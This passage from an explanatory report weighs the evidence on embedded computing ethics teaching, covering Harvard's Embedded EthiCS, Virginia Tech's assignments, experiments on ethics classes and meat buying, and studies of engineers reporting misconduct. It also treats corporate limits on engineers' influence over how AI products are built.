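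### Northeastern's evaluation

Kopec and colleagues evaluated Northeastern's modules because they thought the popularity of embedding ethics had outpaced the evidence that it works. They reported positive results, but the evaluation was not independent because one of them, Magnani, had taught some of the modules. Northeastern's program also aims to change students' beliefs, such as the belief that technology is a neutral tool. Students who come to agree that design involves values do not necessarily apply that when they work on, for example, a database.

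### What happened without visiting philosophers

Virginia Tech tried a version that taught ethics mainly through assignments that computer science staff set and graded. *Embedded Ethics in CS* (Farghally, Seyam and Ellis, 2025) reports surveys of students at the beginning and end of three courses in spring 2024. In the data structures and algorithms course, for instance, students learned to calculate an algorithm's carbon footprint and wrote about its designer's responsibility. After reading about organ donation, they also proposed guidelines to prevent discrimination in priority queues, which systems use to decide whom to serve first.

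Students earned a little extra credit for answering, and response rates were high: 444 of 570 students in the second-year course, 121 of 146 in the algorithms course, and 38 of 39 in a final-year software project. There was no control group. In the first two courses, students became more confident that they knew how ethical issues might arise in their careers, could reason about such issues, and could defend a position. Confidence in identifying the issues, which the other skills depend on, rose significantly in the second-year course but not in the algorithms course.

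In the final-year project, students improved significantly on only one of the six questions. With 38 students, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. Farghally and colleagues also note that these students had already taken a required stand-alone ethics course, which may have raised their confidence before the project. If so, the result slightly supports stand-alone courses, which the founders of Embedded EthiCS distrusted.

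Exactly half of the students in each of the first two Virginia Tech courses wanted similar assignments in other computer science courses. In most of Harvard's pilot classes, over 80% of students were interested in learning more ethics, but that is a different question from whether they wanted more assignments. Students in the algorithms course had written four reports on top of their programming projects, so they may have valued ethics and still not wanted the extra work. A program that adds modules throughout a degree should expect some students to feel the same fatigue.

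### What the field leaves unmeasured

These studies are typical of research on computing ethics education. *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers published between 1983 and 2022 in the main computing education venues of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of these, 69 evaluated the teaching, and most of those relied on student surveys, course evaluations and the instructors' own reflections. Only four papers described a purpose-built evaluation instrument, one of them Toronto's, and all four used scales on which students rated themselves or their course. Evaluations rarely measured students' demonstrated knowledge of ethics.

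The review covers only papers in selected venues up to August 2022 that used the word "ethics" or a variation of it, so it leaves out Harvard's pilot article and Toronto's two later studies. Brown and colleagues explain the gap by noting that ethical questions are open-ended, large computing courses depend on automatic grading, and instructors who are unsure how to judge an argument may give credit for participation. They also suspect that some instructors have never defined what a student should be able to do after the lesson, which would make learning hard to test.

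Self-reports are a weak measure of students' ability to notice ethical problems, because students would need to know how many they had missed. The students in the clothing exercise could have rated themselves highly, since they didn't know they had overlooked anything. Students also know which answers their teachers hope for, and in most of these studies the people who ran the program also evaluated it. Brown and colleagues recommend trying external evaluators and laboratory studies, partly because students may feel pressure when their own instructors ask the questions.

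*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that training in computing ethics was most strongly associated with two measures of people's sense of agency, personal effectiveness (a coefficient of 0.30) and system responsiveness (0.27). Training was more weakly associated with valuing ethics training (0.11), and its association with valuing marginalized perspectives was not statistically significant. These are correlations, and people who already feel effective may be more likely to take ethics courses. But they give another reason to treat confidence and values separately, because they suggest that confidence can rise without an equal change in what people care about.

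There is even less evidence about theory courses, although Harvard was already adding modules to them in 2018. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a position paper in favor of embedding ethics in the mathematical part of computer science, says the movement's "deepest claim" is that graduates will reason ethically about the systems they build. Its authors know of no one who has tested that claim for theory courses, and they propose checking whether students carry ethical reasoning into their later technical courses.

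Researchers could turn Grosz's clothing exercise into such a check. They would give students with and without modules the same technical design task, leaving ethics out of the instructions. Graders who did not know which students had taken modules would then count how many raised an ethical concern. The task would have to come months after the last module, in a course with no obvious connection to ethics, or students might guess its purpose. The check would also require a comparison group, which becomes harder to find as a program reaches more students.

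## Can this teaching change how AI is built?

Embedded EthiCS can change an AI product only through its graduates. Someone who took the modules has to notice a problem in the product, work out why it matters and what might fix it, and raise it with colleagues. Then someone with authority has to listen, and the company has to change what it builds. The modules prepare students for the first three steps, but the last two depend on the company, which the program doesn't control.

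According to *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* (Ferdman and Ratti, 2024), Grosz and colleagues want students to identify harmful consequences early in the design process and to remove or reduce them. The founders' case depends on this timing because engineers often choose the training data and what a model will predict before a lawyer or regulator sees the product. The developers of the health care algorithm in Pope's module made that kind of choice when they used costs as a proxy for patients' needs.

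David Malan is more concerned with whether graduates will speak up. He told the Harvard Gazette that managers too often ask them to do things they don't feel in a position to question. He uses CS50's ethics questions to try to prepare them for this. Huzeyfe Demirtas, one of the program's postdocs, encounters an earlier problem in students who say "I'm just coding" and see no ethical question at all.

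Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. If, to use invented numbers, each of the five steps succeeds half the time, about 3 problems in 100 lead to a changed product. If teaching raised the success rate of the first three steps to 80%, about 13 in 100 would. But if managers listened to only one complaint in ten, the same teaching would lead to a changed product for fewer than 3 problems in 100. The modules' effect therefore depends heavily on employers.

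### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Lattman ends her Crimson article with Facemash, a website Mark Zuckerberg built in 2003, while he was a Harvard student, where students ranked one another by attractiveness. In his apology after the outcry, he wrote that he had understood some parts were "still a little sketchy". Lattman concludes that he knew the project was dubious and made it anyway. She also describes a teaching fellow's roommate who took a job at Meta. The fellow doubted that the roommate thought much about the ethics of the job, given the huge salary.

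An apology is weak evidence of what its writer thought beforehand, and the roommate story is secondhand. The roommate also apparently wasn't thinking about ethics, which fits the founders' diagnosis better than Lattman's. But if a salary gives someone a reason not to think about ethics, practice may not help much. The founders could reply that a vague sense that something is "sketchy" is easy to put aside, and that people will find a problem harder to ignore if they can say exactly what is wrong. To know whether that is true, we would need to see how people act after they have studied ethics.

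Just giving people a set of principles seems to do little. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, received the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. The others heard only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in each of 11 scenarios. Most of the scenarios were adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online.

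The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario. In one, 5 of the 49 professionals with the code would have downloaded company data to a personal drive to work at home, compared with 6 of the 56 without it. The difference between the two conditions was mild, since the control group had also heard that its employer cared about ethics, and a modest effect could go undetected in groups of this size. A code is also quite different from a module, in which students argue about a case.

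One result is more encouraging for teaching with cases. A scenario resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written such software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers connect their own decisions to stories like this one. However, students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

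### What an ethics class did to students' lunches

There is better evidence that a class can change conduct, although it concerns food rather than software. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) reviewed the few direct studies then available, which suggested no overall effect but were too few to settle the question.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) then reported a controlled experiment in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half the students read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a video about it. The rest did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in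 the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change, partly because philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating about as much of it. The decline lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students buying slightly less meat, and only one student appeared to become vegetarian.

A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, while purchases in a comparison group held steady. Receipts were available for only 113 of the students who took the class. The teaching assistants had varied diets, whereas everyone who taught the meat sessions in the first experiment was vegetarian.

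Other results are less favorable. The first experiment also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in each group about 10% of those who redeemed them chose vegetarian or vegan food. Few students used the vouchers, so this test could easily have missed an effect. Students who had read the case against spending on luxuries were less likely to say they would avoid such spending, so the argument may have backfired. The follow-up also describes an experiment with economics students at Occidental College, where the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% after a class on climate and health. It had almost returned to its original level by the end of the academic year, much as the confidence of Toronto's students faded between semesters.

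The meat experiments are encouraging for Embedded EthiCS because a 50-minute discussion, no longer than a typical module, changed what students did when nobody was asking them about ethics. But it is unusually easy to act on a conviction at lunch. Students choose their own meals, give up little, and can choose again the next day, whereas an engineer with doubts about a dataset may have to persuade a whole team. The researchers also knew which change to look for, because the article students read argued for one conclusion, whereas two engineers who reason well may still disagree about what to do.

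Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that people apply a lesson more readily when they can easily see how it connects to their situation. This is an argument for teaching ethics inside computer science courses, since a student who discussed biased hiring data in a machine learning course may be more likely to remember the problem at work than one who learned about it in a general ethics course.

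### From noticing to reporting

Engineers' survey answers suggest that ethics training may do more to help them notice a problem than to get them to report it. Cech and Finelli (2022), in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals’ Reasoning*, surveyed 120 employed American engineers recruited through an online platform for paid tasks. Each engineer imagined discovering that their boss was falsifying information about a phone camera project. In one version, for example, the boss hid how toxic the materials were, and in another, whether the camera worked equally well on light and dark skin.

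The engineers rated their agreement with several statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows how much lower the ratings were among engineers who remembered a given kind of undergraduate training, adjusted for their background and the version they read.

| Training remembered | Share of engineers | "Irrelevant to my work" | Reporting is "outside my comfort zone" | Colleagues "might respect me less" |
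|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical responsibilities | 32% | 1.00 lower | 0.14 lower | 0.03 lower |
| Responsibilities to public welfare | 19% | 0.86 lower | 0.47 lower | 0.50 lower |
| Effects of engineering on society | 29% | 0.76 lower | 0.37 lower | 0.14 lower |

Engineers with training were much less likely to dismiss the fraud as irrelevant to their work, and all three differences are statistically significant. None of the differences in the last two columns is significant at the usual 5% level, although three come fairly close. Training in public welfare looks the most promising for reporting, but only about 23 people remembered having it.

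The survey can't establish that the training caused any of this. The engineers were recalling lessons from years earlier, and those who care about ethics may remember them better. Across the whole sample, engineers on average leaned towards agreeing that reporting their boss would be outside their comfort zone. Cech and Finelli conclude that better teaching is probably not enough without reliable ways to report concerns and more support for people who report them.

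### Who decides inside a company

According to McNamara and colleagues, some Volkswagen engineers objected to management about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. The cars went on sale despite their objections. The excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone, and by 2018 the company had paid $30 billion in compensation.

In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) argues that efforts to reform technology through better design rely too much on individual engineers, who usually have little power over company strategy. Executives can keep a controversial project secret or divide it among teams so that few people understand the whole. When engineers do find out and protest, they often resign or lose their place on the project. Companies also have financial reasons not to listen. After Facebook and Twitter announced that they would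 invest in privacy, security and fighting misinformation and abuse, their share prices fell sharply.

Green's most telling example is Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. Google objected to a paper they had written with colleagues about the harms of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, then fired Gebru and later Mitchell. Their job was to notice and raise such problems, and an ordinary engineer who remembers a module or two has much less standing to do so.

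Surveys suggest that commercial pressure is common. Cech and Finelli cite interviews in which nearly three-quarters of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma at work, and a study in which almost one in four found it hard to balance professional ethics with their employer's demands. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports that 14 of 22 software developers whose priority was meeting deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of 25 whose priority was satisfying investors. Developers who put quality first reported significantly less interference than either group. The groups are tiny, but the pattern fits Green's argument.

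Sources also disagree about which decisions belong to engineers. According to the program's website, which Lattman quotes, students should learn to ask whether a technology ought to exist, as well as whether they can build it. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) instead treats whether to develop a particular tool as a question of business ethics, to be settled above the development team. If companies work this way, graduates may be well trained to answer a question that their employers don't ask them.

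Many decisions never reach an executive. An engineer may choose a data structure, decide which groups to test a model on, or notice that a dataset contains personal information. In these cases one person can sometimes change the product directly, as a Toronto student did by adding accessibility features during a placement. Modules tied to technical details, like CS50's exercise on storing recordings of speech, prepare students for these choices, but they help much less when the harm comes from the business model.

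Engineers can also act together. Green credits many improvements to collective action by technology workers and to outside pressure from activists, journalists and scholars. In 2018, for example, Google engineers organized against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract to develop AI to analyze drone footage. Such a campaign needs people who can recognize a problem and explain it to colleagues, and the modules teach both skills. But a student who has only practiced judging for herself may not think of organizing. Lattman left her CS 51 module unsure whether an engineer with a harmful assignment should refuse, picket or quit.

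### Personal conduct and politics

Ferdman and Ratti think that embedded ethics often confuses moral questions with political ones. In their terms, moral questions are about how an individual ought to act, while political questions are about shared institutions and who has the authority to decide when people disagree. They worry that this confusion leaves it unclear who is responsible and hides the need for solutions that no engineer can supply alone.

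They illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. Suppose a team with limited resources for training a car's software must choose between making the car better at recognizing pedestrians with darker skin and reducing accidents overall while leaving those pedestrians at greater risk. Which option is right is a moral question, but whether the engineers should make that choice is a political one. A module could ask students to compare alternatives such as an expert panel or a democratic vote. Politics also matters because of scale. A driving rule that seems harmless in one car could systematically disadvantage a group once every car follows it, even if no engineer did anything blameworthy.

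As a remedy, Ferdman and Ratti propose planning each module around an explicit learning goal of making ethical attention a habit, a moral question about the technology, and a political one. Teachers usually ask "what would you do?", and Ferdman and Ratti want them also to ask "what needs to change?" In the CS 51 essay, students addressed only the first question, by discussing what a software engineer should do about a foreseeable harm. Goetze's exercise on the self-driving car crash came closer to the proposal, because students had to trace responsibility through a series of decision-makers.

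In a later statement, Ratti and Ferdman add that students who recognize a problem but have no power over it may feel helpless, and that thinking about larger-scale change can restore their sense of agency. That is plausible, but students could also conclude that one engineer's efforts are pointless. Ferdman and Ratti's module is a hypothetical example that they have not tested. They concede that the political part is harder to connect to a course's technical material, and recommend linking modules to broader courses on social and political life, including stand-alone ones. This would bring back some of what the founders of Harvard's program had hoped to avoid.

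### Too narrow, or not ambitious enough

In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) make the most sweeping criticism of the content. They reject the ideal of the "ethical unicorn", a technologist who picks up some ethics and can then solve social problems without help from other fields. They think a quick ethics module can encourage this illusion. They recall the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge. An official inquiry blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper, but a later study of the organizations involved found that badly written contracts had left responsibilities confused.

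Raji and colleagues examined a list of 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities and could read the full syllabus for 84. Computer science departments ran 83 of the courses, and explicitly interdisciplinary departments ran four. Only five courses were taught across disciplines or had entry requirements loose enough for students from different majors to take them together. None explicitly discussed the limits of its own discipline's approach to AI ethics.

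These figures describe AI ethics courses in general, and Harvard's program avoids part of the problem by involving philosophers. Raji and colleagues direct their criticism of modules mainly at those that computer scientists develop for themselves. They also say that teaching individual morality has not noticeably changed how students later work, but their source is a 1991 article on moral education, published long before Embedded EthiCS began.

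Even so, philosophy is only one of the fields they have in mind. They recommend that students work on projects with people from other disciplines, hear from people an algorithm has harmed, and learn to recognize when a problem needs someone else's expertise. A Harvard module usually has one philosopher and a class of computer science students, who may list the people a product affects without ever meeting any of them. A module could include a guest, but a joint project with another department would need far more time than one or two class sessions.

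Matthew Kopec, the program's director, has acknowledged such limits. In 2023 he told Wang, for the Harvard Crimson column *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, that the program depends on computer science professors, who have limited time, to integrate the ethics material well. One student told Wang that nobody had graded the essay for the CS 51 module. Kopec said that a permanent faculty position in each department for teaching interdisciplinary courses on computing ethics "solves a lot of problems". He also said that the program focuses narrowly on computer scientists. Wang concluded that Harvard needed to do more, such as offering technical courses for policy students and perhaps a new degree program in technology and society.

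Students worried about where AI is heading also wanted more ambition. Nikola Jurkovic, an undergraduate exploring a self-designed degree on "ensuring AI has a positive impact", told Wang that far more effort was going into making technology powerful than into steering it well. Naomi Bashkansky, of the Harvard AI Safety Team, told Lattman that the lectures should have "a more grandiose goal". She doubted they would lead anyone to question their career and turn to more ethical work.

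Bashkansky's goal of redirecting careers would avoid the weakest part of the causal chain, because graduates can choose an employer themselves, as they choose lunch, but need a manager to listen if they want to change a product. Many Harvard students will face that choice. Lattman reports that about 17% of graduating seniors go into the technology industry and another 40% into consulting or finance, where much of the work also involves technology. But a lecture meant to redirect careers would probably have to argue for a conclusion, as the article on meat did, and that would fit awkwardly in a program that aims to teach students to reason through controversial questions for themselves.
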